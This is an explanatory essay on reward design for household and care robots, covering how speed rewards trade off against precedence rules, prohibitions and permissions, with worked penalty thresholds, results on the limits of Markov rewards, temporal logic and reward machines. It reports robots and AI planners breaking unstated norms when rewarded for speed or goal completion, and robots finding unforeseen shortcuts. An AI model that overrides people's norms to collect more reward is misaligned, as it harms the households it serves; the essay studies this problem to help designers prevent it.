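# Specifying task order and social norms in reward design for service robots

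## What does a reward tell a household robot, and what do people expect besides?

Service robots work for people outside factories. They fetch, clean and cook, and in care settings they may help someone wash or remember to take a pill. Some of them learn part of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total. Reward design means choosing the reward so that the behaviour with the highest total is also the behaviour people want.

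People want a household robot to finish its chores, but they also expect it to do them in a certain order, stay out of some rooms, and occasionally leave people in peace. A reward for speed alone doesn't specify any of these additional expectations.

### How a robot learns from a number

Suppose a robot has to clear a table and load the dishwasher. The *state* of the scene at each moment includes where the robot stands, which plates are still out and whether the dishwasher is open. In each state the robot has a choice of *actions*, such as picking up a plate or driving to the sink. Actions can go wrong (a plate may slip), so each one leads to several possible next states with certain probabilities. The states, the actions, those probabilities and a reward for each step make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement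 Learning Agents*, call it the most widely used model for designing artificial agents that act under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Anything in the past that still matters, such as whether someone has eaten, therefore has to be part of the state.

A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. To compare two policies, a designer compares the rewards that each can expect to collect. The usual sum is

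V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state s, R is the reward for entering a state, and E is the average over runs of the same policy, which vary by chance. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for a loaded dishwasher counts as about 8.2 if it arrives after 20 steps and about 5.5 if it arrives after 60. So discounting can favour finishing early even when the designer has specified nothing about time.

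The robot usually does not know the rewards in advance. Makarova and Abbas give the simple example of a robot that must reach a point B, with a positive reward at B, −100 at obstacles and 0 everywhere else. The robot learns these values by moving around while already trying to collect as much reward as it can. An optimal policy is one with the highest value from every state, regardless of anything else about it. By this measure, a policy that takes away a plate while someone is still eating from it is better if doing so earns a slightly higher total.

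### What a speed reward looks like

A *speed reward* is any reward that is higher when a task finishes sooner, usually because the robot receives a small penalty at every time step. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used one to train robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot loses 1 point at every step, with no further penalty for a successful finish and a large one for a failed attempt. They apply no discount, so a successful run that takes 3,000 steps scores 1,000 points more than one that takes 4,000. They describe this reward as applicable to "essentially any task", which seems right, since it needs only a step counter and a person who labels each attempt a success or a failure. With this reward, their training method more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and on a varied pile of laundry.

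Making espresso also has an order, but a robot can't brew coffee it hasn't ground, so the label "success" already implies that the robot followed the order. In contrast, a robot can physically give a medication reminder before breakfast even when the reminder should come after.

Laundry falls somewhere in between, because a robot can start folding a shirt that is still crumpled. *ALOE* (2026) presents another training method for robot arms. Its laundry reward has the same penalty of 1 per step, plus a hand-written list of failures. The robot fails if it grasps several layers of cloth at once, keeps shaking the clothes, or begins to fold before it has flattened the garment. Packing a phone into its box has a different list. The per-step penalty stays the same across tasks, but someone had to think of the flattening rule and add it for laundry.

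### The home-care robot

Makarova and Abbas offer an example that puts the two kinds of requirement side by side. A home-care robot assists an elderly person in the morning. It has three tasks: help her in and out of the shower, prepare a simple breakfast, and remind her to take her medication. Its reward is higher the less time the three tasks take together. The people around it, meanwhile, expect the following:

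- On most days, breakfast comes after the shower.
- Every day, medication comes after breakfast, except on fasting days.
- The robot may let her tarry a bit over her coffee.

The quickest order of the three tasks may clash with these expectations. Makarova and Abbas think a reward for finishing quickly is simple enough to write, but they call designing one that balances speed with all of these expectations "full of pitfalls". They propose using the reward only for the tasks and stating the norms separately, as a constraint on which policies are acceptable. The morning scene is only an illustration, and their experiments use two abstract MDPs, one with four states and one with six.

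Even this illustration is less precise than it looks. "Most days" doesn't specify when breakfast may come first. The exception for fasting days lifts the rule about the order of breakfast and pill, but doesn't specify when the pill is due on a day without breakfast. "A bit" could mean five minutes or forty. A human carer would settle all this without noticing, or would ask, but the robot's programmer has to settle it in advance or give the robot a way to find out.

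### Goals, orders, prohibitions and permissions

Makarova and Abbas use the word *norm* for a statement of obligation, permission or prohibition. This vocabulary comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with such notions. In the traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, an act can be obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible or optional. An omissible act is one that a person may leave undone. An optional act, like having a second cup of coffee, is one that a person may either do or leave undone. Having separate names for the requirements of the morning routine makes them easier to discuss.

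A *task goal* is a state that the robot should bring about: she has showered, breakfast is on the table, she has had her reminder. Goals do not specify an order, so all six possible sequences of these three tasks reach the same goals.

A *precedence rule* requires one activity to come before another. The rule that medication follows breakfast eliminates three of the six sequences. Adding the rule that breakfast follows the shower leaves only one: shower, breakfast, medication. Neither rule requires the robot to do any of the tasks, so a robot that sits on its charger all morning breaks neither. Designers therefore have to state the goals and the precedence rules together.

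The notation in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) shows the difference. A norm is written as a qualifier applied to simple statements about who does what. The qualifier "must" takes a single statement, such as "the buyer pays the seller", while "before" takes a pair, such as "the customer pays" and "the waiter serves the food". The paper also requires a separate step, called grounding, that ties the abstract terms to things and behaviours in a particular place. Grounding takes judgment for the home-care robot, because someone has to decide, for example, whether half a slice of toast counts as breakfast.

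A *prohibition* rules something out. Makarova and Abbas mention respect for private spaces and cultural notions of decency. An obvious example is a room that the robot should not enter. A precedence rule also forbids something, but only temporarily, as when the robot must not give a reminder until she has eaten. A ban on entering the bedroom has no such end point, although it may well have conditions. The robot has to be in the bathroom to help her into the shower, for example, but she may want it to leave while she washes.

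A *permission* rules nothing out, so the robot cannot violate it. It matters only when the robot has some other demand to meet. Here the robot's job is to move the morning along, and the permission excuses it from doing so while she finishes her coffee. Read literally, the example allows the robot to let her linger but does not forbid it to clear the cup away after two minutes. If the household means that nobody should hurry her, someone has to state that as a prohibition.

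### Norms, preferences and safety limits

According to Tomic and colleagues, a norm picks out behaviour that is "illegal but nevertheless possible". The robot is able to announce the pill first, for example, even if a norm forbids it. The possibility of violation distinguishes norms from facts about what the robot can do, but not from a household's other requirements, which the robot can also fail to meet.

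*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated household weeks for testing robots, with episodes that separate personal preferences, physical safety and norms fairly well. In a preference episode, a resident called Margaret mentions a drink she likes on Tuesday, and the robot should remember it on Thursday. The safety episodes involve requests that could hurt someone, such as bringing a hot teapot to a young child. The norm episodes follow a family through the Korean Lunar New Year, when the robot has to observe the holiday's customs.

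Preferences, norms and safety limits can be told apart by who can set them aside. Margaret can drop her preference at any time by asking for something else. Other people in the household also rely on a norm, so one person's change of mind may not be enough to set it aside. A safety limit applies whatever anyone wants, because the teapot is still hot.

The test does not sort every instruction neatly, because the same instruction can have different reasons behind it. "Medication after breakfast" might be her preference, a family habit, or a requirement of the prescription because the drug is hard on an empty stomach. The robot should behave the same way in all three cases on an ordinary day, but not on a fasting day. The family can suspend the order if it is a custom, but if it protects her stomach, the exception is a question for a doctor or pharmacist. A specification that records only "pill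 after breakfast, except when fasting" leaves out the reason for the order, so it doesn't show who should decide on the exception.

Preference and safety can also conflict within a single request. In one of Kim and colleagues' episodes, a child asks for a blue cup that she believes holds juice, but the robot has heard that it holds wine. A polite refusal fails the test because the cup is still within her reach, so the robot has to move it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a less clear conflict, in which there is water on a hallway floor and a woman is crouched against the wall, crying. The robot could dry the floor or comfort her, and Han, Kim and Jo regard neither choice as simply correct.

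### Why the rest is harder to write down than speed

A cost per step is easier to specify than the other things people expect of a household robot. It takes one line, can be measured with a clock, and applies to every chore in every home. The other expectations are mostly tacit, hold under conditions that people rarely spell out, and differ between households, as fasting days do. Testing has favored the easier part as well. Han and colleagues observe that researchers mainly evaluate the models that plan for household robots on task completion and efficiency.

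*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes an incident that shows how people can overlook a norm until a robot breaks it. A robot sent to fetch coffee left tracks along an office corridor that a cleaner had just mopped, which annoyed the cleaner. Nobody had thought to give the robot a way to detect a freshly washed floor. The norm also depends on the errand, so a rule against ever crossing a wet floor would have been wrong. A robot carrying emergency equipment, for example, should presumably drive straight across.

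*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers something closer to a measurement. It uses 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach an ordinary goal either by respecting an unstated norm or by breaking it. The norms include staying out of private rooms, waiting in a queue and washing used dishes. Three general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded) planned the robot's actions from a picture of the scene and a statement of the goal. On average they reached the goal in 67.4% of cases and kept the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose when Zhao and colleagues named the general kind of norm at stake, and rose further when they stated the exact rule, so the models could often comply once the norm was put into words. The scenes are short and synthetic, and the planners had no speed reward, so these figures don't measure how strongly such a reward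 leads robots to break norms. They do suggest that a description of the goal contains little of what people expect.

Writing the norms down in general terms would help less than one might hope. Gemini 3 Pro improved less when Zhao and colleagues gave it a handful of general norms retrieved from a large collection than when they described the relevant objects in the scene. Knowing a norm seems to be easier than noticing that it applies. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) gives the example of a person in a kitchen who says "hand me the spatula" when several are within reach. The robot should choose a clean one if they are cooking together and a dirty one if they are washing up.

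People do not always agree on which object a norm calls for either. In that study, human participants' choices converged for some norms and varied widely for others. Kim and colleagues add that norms can arise within a country, a community or a single family. When a norm belongs to a single family, its members may be the only people to ask about it.

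## Why does a reward for speed override a household norm?

When a single reward combines a penalty for time taken with a penalty for breaking each norm, a well-trained robot will break a norm whenever the time saved adds more to the reward than the norm's penalty subtracts. The designer chooses the penalty, but the time saved depends on the household, for example on whether someone else is in the bathroom.

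### The morning routine in numbers

Makarova and Abbas give no durations for their home-care robot, so the numbers here are invented. The robot loses 1 point for every minute and *p* points for every broken precedence rule, and the best policy is the one that loses the fewest points. On an ordinary day, both rules apply: breakfast comes after the shower, and medication comes after breakfast. The expected order takes 45 minutes. Starting with breakfast takes 40, perhaps because the bathroom can warm up while the resident eats. Starting with medication, followed by breakfast and then the shower, takes 38.

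| Order | Minutes | Rules broken | Total cost | Total cost if the bathroom is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower, breakfast, medication | 45 | 0 | 45 | 57 |
| Breakfast, shower, medication | 40 | 1 | 40 + p | 40 + p |
| Medication, breakfast, shower | 38 | 2 | 38 + 2p | 38 + 2p |

The other three orders take at least 45 minutes and break one rule each. They are never optimal, because "breakfast, shower, medication" also breaks one rule and takes less time.

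With no penalty, the robot starts with the medication. This order has the lowest total as long as 38 + 2p is less than 40 + p, so the robot keeps to it when p is below 2. When p is between 2 and 5, the robot starts with breakfast. It follows the expected order only when 45 is less than 40 + p, which requires a penalty above 5.

Failures in the middle range are easy to overlook. With a penalty of 3, the robot correctly gives the medication reminder after breakfast and breaks only the shower rule, so someone who tested only the medication rule would find nothing wrong.

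Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 6, and the robot keeps to the expected order for weeks. One morning a visitor is in the bathroom, and waiting adds 12 minutes to the expected order. If the robot serves breakfast first, the visitor will have left by the time the resident wants to shower. The expected order now totals 57 and breakfast first totals 46, including the penalty, so the robot chooses the lower total and serves breakfast first. The reward hasn't changed, but the penalty would now have to be above 17 to keep the robot to the expected order.

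Some families would be happy with breakfast before the shower, since the shower comes first only on most days. However, the robot serves breakfast first because the time saved outweighs the penalty, not because it has recognized an exception. It would break a medically important rule just as readily if that saved as much time for the same penalty.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem. A designer makes sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the scenarios they have in mind, but the robot later meets others. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and plan cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. From a penalty of 6, such a robot could infer that the order is worth more than five minutes on an ordinary morning, but not that it is worth less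 than 17 minutes when someone is in the bathroom.

### Missing, too small or too late

A robot that serves breakfast before the shower may do so for several reasons, and each needs a different repair.

The designer may never have stated the norm. Then p is zero, and the reward has no term for the norm whose weight the designer could raise. The robot may still follow the norm if the expected order happens to be the fastest. In that case, the omission shows up only when task durations change.

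Alternatively, the designer stated the norm but gave it too little weight. A penalty of 3 is too small on an ordinary morning, as is 6 when the bathroom is occupied. A larger penalty would fix both cases, but it is harder to choose one that is large enough for every morning.

Finally, a penalty that is large enough before discounting may be too small if it arrives late. Discounting can also help if the penalty arrives early. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the five extra minutes of the expected order come at the end of the routine and count for about 3.3 points instead of 5. If the robot receives the penalty as soon as it starts breakfast, the penalty counts in full, and even a penalty of 4 would make the robot follow the expected order.

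But if the robot is penalized only when a relative checks its log, four hours after the routine began, the discount will have reduced each point to about 0.09, and a penalty of 6 will count for roughly half a point. The robot then goes back to giving the medication first, because that order loses about 33 points in total, against 36 for the expected order. A penalty this late would have to be about 37 to prevent every violation. Penalizing the robot at the moment it breaks the rule is much better, but it requires a way to detect the violation as it happens.

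### Two early experiments

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) studied what happens when a reward covers only the task, using the example of an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug. In their task "Grab a Milk", a simulated robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It receives 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 at every other step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot hurts a quiet baby by entering its square and comforts a crying baby by entering its square, but the reward doesn't take either effect into account.

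There are 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long. Without discounting, they all earn 3 points no matter how many quiet babies the robot tramples, so the speed reward gives the robot no reason to choose a harmless one. It does penalize a detour to comfort a crying baby. Any longer route on this grid takes at least 20 steps, so the detour loses at least 2 points, and comforting the baby earns none.

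Wu and Lin address this by comparing the robot's policy with data on how people behave. The robot loses points for favouring an action that people almost never take, and gains points for an action that people strongly prefer but the robot neglects. The people in the experiment were simulated too. They wandered at random, but with probability 0.95 they avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them.

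Wu and Lin trained the robot with and without these additional rewards and plotted averages over 1,000 runs. The robot trained with the rewards crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It also comforted more than the simulated people did, because it could plan its whole route around the babies while the people wandered. The additional rewards did not noticeably slow learning.

This clearly shows that an unstated norm can be the sole cause of a problem. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because Wu and Lin generated the human data from the rules they wanted the robot to learn. Keeping a norm may also reduce performance on the task. In another of their simulations, a car could rescue elderly people with dementia from traffic only by driving to them, and the car with additional rewards scored slightly worse on the original driving reward.

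*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) starts from written norms. Its simulated robot, Robby, has to buy batteries in a store. It must pick up the batteries and not some other item, and then pay at the cash register. Robby receives 1 point once it has fulfilled every norm and loses 0.0001 points per step. An attempt lasts at most 2,000 steps, so the time penalty totals at most 0.2 points, and the norms clearly outweigh speed.

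Even so, Robby often failed to learn them. The single point at the end was enough in a store with three items, but with 13 items only one of ten training trials succeeded. The robot has to complete the whole correct sequence by chance before it receives any positive reward. Discounting probably made this harder, because with the discount factor of 0.99 that Tomic and colleagues used, a point that arrives after 500 steps counts for less than 0.01 at the start.

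Robby then received part of the reward for each norm as it fulfilled that norm. Learning improved steadily, even with an added rule that Robby must leave through the door after paying. After four million steps, though, not every trial had come close to the best policy. Robby learned faster when its input described only the objects the norms refer to, which reduced the input from 162 numbers to 39.

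Partial rewards create a new way to gain from breaking a rule, because Robby could violate one rule about order and still collect the points for all the others. Tomic and colleagues therefore stopped all further norm rewards after a violation. In another version, a violation ended the attempt immediately, but they still applied the penalties for the remaining steps so that Robby couldn't avoid them by ending early.

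Every run in this study included some reward for norms, so the study compares two ways of rewarding them and can't show how often Robby would have robbed the store with a reward for speed alone. Wu and Lin's experiment does include that kind of comparison, but in a much simpler world.

### Tuning by trial and error

In practice, designers seem to adjust their rewards until the robot behaves well, without working out the thresholds. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight research teams that described their process had used some version of the same one. They summed several weighted terms, trained a policy, looked at what it did, and changed the weights or the terms by hand until they were satisfied.

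For the morning routine, a designer who worked this way might stop at a penalty of 6. The robot would then behave correctly on every ordinary morning, and the designer would have no reason to adjust the penalty further unless the tests included an occupied bathroom.

At that time, the researchers knew of no work on the consequences of this practice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) examines them and names two kinds of misdesign in its subtitle, "overfitting and invalid task specifications". Overfitting a reward means adjusting it so closely to the test conditions that it fails under others, as the penalty of 6 does. An invalid specification is a more basic mistake, because it gives the wrong behaviour the highest total reward, so even a robot that learned perfectly would do the wrong thing.

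The robot compares total reward over whole mornings, so one-point penalties for lost minutes can add up to more than the six-point penalty for a broken rule. Designers can easily make the second mistake if they judge events one at a time, because six points looks severe next to one.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward by measuring how well its ranking of behaviours matches a person's. For the home-care robot, the designer could ask the family to rank the six orders, once for an ordinary morning and once for a morning with a visitor. If they put the expected order first both times, the designer would learn that 6 is too low without training the robot. The paper cautions that the result may be unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really want. The check also depends on the designer thinking to include a morning with a visitor.

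### Do developers reward real robots for speed?

Some training methods reward speed. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π*0.6, says its training method is meant to improve success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which rises when the robot works faster. Amin and colleagues used a reward with a penalty for each step and a large penalty for failure. It has no separate term for how the robot reaches its goal, so a norm can affect the reward only through the label "success".

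One of their tests shows that this can work. They counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up and the robot finished within 200 seconds. They laid the shirt out in a position from which an earlier policy often folded it incorrectly. After two rounds of training with 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly. It still met the requirement about how to fold the shirt, despite the reward for speed, because every violation counted as a failure.

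The same approach could preserve the order of the morning routine if the people labelling the attempts knew the household's rules. However, it would penalize the robot as much for serving breakfast before the shower as for not serving breakfast at all.

Other training methods reward speed in less obvious ways. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes robots that learn from a prediction of how many steps remain until the goal. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but its discount factor still makes earlier success worth more.

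Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on delicate work, such as driving screws and plugging in cables, and the arms became up to three times faster at the hardest part. In half of its attempts to insert an Ethernet connector, the robot was faster than every human demonstration. When the connector didn't go in at first, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which nobody had demonstrated. This behavior is useful for inserting a connector, but it also shows that a robot rewarded for early success can find shortcuts nobody has thought of, presumably including some that people would have wanted to forbid.

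Physical Intelligence's next general model, *π0.7*, takes speed as an instruction rather than a reward. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled training episodes with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask for the highest quality, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than about 85% of the recorded episodes for that task. Some of the training data came from π*0.6 during its reinforcement learning, so the new model also learned from behaviour shaped by the older speed reward.

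Ai and colleagues remark that faster episodes are often better, with fewer mistakes. This is plausible for folding a shirt, where fumbling takes time, but in the morning routine the fastest order breaks the most rules. The robot's response to the instruction "fast and without mistakes" would depend on whether the people labelling the data had counted a pill before breakfast as a mistake. It would also depend on the separate high-level policy or human supervisor that chooses the next step in their system, so a rule about the order of chores would have to apply there.

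Methods of making robots faster put the order of steps at risk when they let the robot search for its own way of finishing sooner. *RePace* (2026) compares six methods, several of which instead change the timing of recorded demonstrations. Training on a faster version of the same demonstration gives the robot no particular incentive to rearrange its steps.

These results show that speed rewards work and are in use on real robots, but not that they have already caused robots to break norms in people's homes. The robots were folding laundry, making coffee and plugging in cables, and none had to choose between task orders that matter to a family.

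### Human operators

People still make many of the decisions that a household robot would need norms for. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes Tau Robotics' San Francisco pilot, open to 1,000 households, in which a humanoid robot cleans for $30 an hour. Remote technicians wearing VR goggles see through the robot's cameras, supervise the AI that controls it, and step in when it gets stuck. According to Alexander Koch, the company's chief executive, the robot can't determine where to vacuum, and humans mostly direct it. A technician who sees someone asleep can leave the bedroom for later, even without a written rule.

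Training also relies on people. In Amin and colleagues' work, they label attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, an operator decides when the newly trained policy should take over from the general one and marks each attempt as a success or failure. These people have many chances to notice a broken norm, but their main job is to judge whether the robot completed the task.

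Koch expects to phase out Tau's technicians around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, thinks it will take another decade before robots can clean homes effectively. Koch also says Tau will train its robots first to imitate human performance and then to exceed it. If exceeding it includes working faster, someone will have to specify what technicians now handle, such as which room to leave until later.

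## Can a reward say "first this, then that"?

The calculations above subtracted *p* points for every broken precedence rule, but didn't specify how the robot's software would detect a broken rule. In an MDP, the reward can't depend on anything in the past that the state doesn't record. Suppose the state records the robot's location, the resident's location and the time, but not whether she has eaten. At half past eight on both Monday and Tuesday, the robot gives her a medication reminder in the kitchen. She had breakfast at eight on Monday, but hasn't eaten on Tuesday. The state and the action are the same on both days, so the reward must be too.

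A penalty of 6 on that step therefore applies to every reminder. All six orders of the three tasks lose the same 6 points, so their ranking by minutes doesn't change and the robot still starts with the medication. If a reminder earns fewer than 6 points, the robot does best by never giving one.

Sometimes the room contains evidence of what has already happened. A dirty bowl in the sink suggests that she has eaten, and a reward could depend on the bowl. But that evidence disappears once the robot washes the bowl, so the state needs to include a record of whether she has eaten. Temporal logic offers a systematic way to build such a record. Even with one, a reward cannot express some other things people might want from a robot.

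### Tasks that no ordinary reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward for a learning agent, Bob. They ask whether a suitable reward always exists, which depends on what counts as a task. They consider three possibilities:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set has to be optimal, and every other policy has to be worse.
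- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might rank the expected morning order above breakfast first, and both above medication first, and have no view about the rest.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories**, meaning particular sequences of states and actions. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a subgoal in under twenty.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environment. They assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies, and deterministic rewards, and they compare policies by their value from the starting state.

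One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions. The agent should use each action in exactly one state, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. For example, a household robot might pass two places at a table and have to leave salt at one and pepper at the other. The state records only which place the robot has reached. Let x₁ and y₁ be the rewards for leaving salt and pepper at the first place, and x₂ and y₂ the rewards for leaving them at the second. The two acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and y₁ + x₂. The two unacceptable policies, which leave the same thing twice, earn x₁ + x₂ and y₁ + y₂. Each pair adds up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This still holds with discounting, which shrinks x₂ and y₂ by the same factor.

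If the state also recorded what the robot had left at the first place, the reward would be easy to write. The same is true of breakfast and medication.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks among randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Nearly every condition they tried produced some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none, but it needs a complete description of the environment. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which would matter to a company that wanted to ship the same reward to every home.

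### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three broad classes of task that are difficult to express with Markovian rewards. Under their strict standard, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks *all* policies as the task does, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting conditions and discount factor. They chose this standard because training on a complicated problem rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always picks the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. Their results therefore don't rule out a robot learning to keep a norm.

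When a task has several aims, each with its own reward, if any single reward reproduces the desired ranking of policies, so does some weighted sum of the separate rewards. A single reward therefore can't express lexicographic priority, where speed counts only among policies that are equally good at keeping the norms, unless the rewards are related in a way that makes the priority pointless (for instance, if one is always the opposite of the other).

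Suppose the penalty for an early reminder is 100 points and each minute subtracts 1 point. A policy that saves ten minutes a day but gives the reminder too early on one morning in twenty gains 10 points a day from the time saved and loses an average of 5 to penalties. The weighted sum therefore ranks it above a policy that never breaks the rule, even though a strict priority would rank it below. Raising the penalty to 1,000 gives the same result for a policy that breaks the rule on one morning in two hundred. Skalse and Abate show that, except in degenerate cases, a single reward also cannot express "maximize speed as long as compliance stays above a threshold".

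The next class involves risk. A family may prefer a routine that always takes 45 minutes to one that averages 43 but occasionally takes 90. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that large losses count disproportionately. Skalse and Abate prove that no new reward can reproduce this effect. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. These sequences include many that could never occur in a given home, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge exceptions for particular environments.

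Finally, Skalse and Abate consider modal tasks, which concern what the agent *could* do. For example, an agent might be required to always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. A home-care robot might have to stay able to reach the resident within a minute. For any one home, an ordinary reward can express this requirement, because the designer can list the places that are too far away. No single reward works for every possible home, unless the requirement didn't really depend on what was possible. Skalse and Abate think using a separate reward for each environment goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which should cope with unknown surroundings. I expect this objection to matter less for a robot that maps its home anyway.

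Recording past events, such as breakfast, in the state doesn't solve the problem with priorities, because the theorem about weighted sums holds for every MDP. Precedence rules alone are much easier to handle.

### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about sequences of steps. LTLf is the version for sequences that end, as a morning does. Its basic symbols stand for events. Let *s* be true at the step when the shower is finished, *b* at the step when breakfast is finished, and *m* at any step when the robot gives a medication reminder. The usual signs for "not" (¬) and "and" (∧) combine them, along with operators for time:

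- **Next**, ◦φ: φ is true at the following step.
- **Until**, φ U ψ: ψ is true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- **Eventually**, ♢φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
- **Always**, □φ: φ is true from now until the end.

"No medication before breakfast" can be written as a description of its own violation:

(¬b) U (m ∧ ¬b)

The formula is true if the robot gives a reminder at some step and breakfast has not finished at that step or any earlier one. If the robot gives the reminder at the same step that breakfast finishes, the rule is not broken.

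Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, use such violation specifications for norms of several kinds. One advantage they mention is that the robot has nothing to gain from prolonging its task, as it might if it earned points for every step on which it complied. (The formula has no exception for fasting days, which would need a further clause.)

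Two more obvious formulas mean something else. The first is ¬m U b, "no reminder until breakfast". The "until" operator requires breakfast to take place, so if she skips it and the robot correctly says nothing, the formula is false even though nobody has broken the rule. The second, ♢(s ∧ ♢(b ∧ ♢m)), requires a shower, then breakfast, then a reminder. It describes the three goals in order but doesn't forbid anything, so a robot that gives one reminder at seven o'clock and another after breakfast satisfies it.

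### Two mornings through an automaton

Standard algorithms turn any LTLf formula into an automaton. The automaton for early medication has three memory states: "waiting", "cleared" and "broken". It starts in "waiting". If breakfast finishes, it moves to "cleared". If the robot gives a reminder and breakfast has not finished, it moves to "broken". Otherwise it stays in "waiting". It never leaves "cleared" or "broken".

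Here are the expected order and the quickest order from the earlier example:

| Event number | Expected order | Memory state afterwards | Quickest order | Memory state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | waiting | – | waiting |
| 1 | Shower finished | waiting | Reminder given | broken |
| 2 | Breakfast finished | cleared | Breakfast finished | broken |
| 3 | Reminder given | cleared | Shower finished | broken |

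By the end of both mornings she has showered, eaten and had her reminder. The room may look the same, but the memory states differ.

To use this in training, the designer combines the automaton with the MDP. Each new state is a pair (x, q), where x is the old state and q is the memory state. When the robot acts, x changes with the same probabilities as before, and q changes according to the events of that step. The new reward is

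R′(x, q, a) = R(x, a) − p if the automaton enters "broken", and R(x, a) otherwise.

Monday's and Tuesday's reminders now occur in different states, so they can have different rewards. The policy can also depend on q, which matters just as much because the robot needs to act differently before and after breakfast. The combined model is an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning method applies to it. The robot also receives the penalty at the moment of the violation.

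Combining an MDP that has 1,000 states with the three-state automaton triples the state space to 3,000. The rule that breakfast follows the shower, whose violation formula is (¬s) U (b ∧ ¬s), adds another three-state automaton and brings the total to 3 × 3 × 1,000 = 9,000. With ten such rules, there would be about 59 million states.

That count is too high, because only seven of the nine combinations can occur. Once the robot has broken the shower rule by serving breakfast too early, the medication rule can't still be waiting for breakfast. Breakfast also can't have cleared the medication rule while the shower rule is still waiting for either breakfast or the shower.

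Neufeld and colleagues reduce the number of states further by sending the automaton back after each violation, so that a second early reminder counts as a second violation. For the medication rule, the automaton returns to "waiting" instead of staying in "broken". The state then only has to record whether she has eaten and whether she has showered, which gives four combinations and 4,000 states.

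A designer could have added those two facts to the state by hand. For simple precedence rules, the automaton mostly keeps the designer from leaving out a needed fact. It becomes more useful when it is harder to see what the state must record, as with the rule "after a fall, no chores until someone has checked on her".

### Reward machines

The three-state automaton and its penalty together form a simple *reward machine*. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one by a finite set of memory states, a starting state, possibly some final states, a rule for moving between them, and a rule that assigns a reward function to each memory state. This last rule lets the robot earn different rewards for the same action at different stages of a task. A separate *labelling function* determines which events occurred at each step.

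The running example is a robot that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in a state where the robot has no coffee yet. It moves to a second state when the robot picks up coffee, and gives 1 point when the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the attempt with no points.

A reward machine can represent any reward that depends on the past through a finite number of patterns that automata can recognize. It can represent "no more than two reminders", because it only has to distinguish none, one, two and too many, but it can't represent a reward that depends on an unlimited count. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) proposed reward machines as a common format into which designers could translate rewards written in various formal languages.

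The robot could learn on the combined states, but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it would be ignoring useful information. The designer wrote the machine, so the learning algorithm can be given access to it. Their main method, counterfactual experiences, works out after each real step what reward and next memory state the machine would have produced from every other memory state. If the robot gives a reminder after breakfast, the algorithm also records that the same reminder in "waiting" would have lost *p* points and led to "broken". The robot can learn that early reminders are penalized without giving any. The inference is sound as long as the physical step would have gone the same way, which the method assumes.

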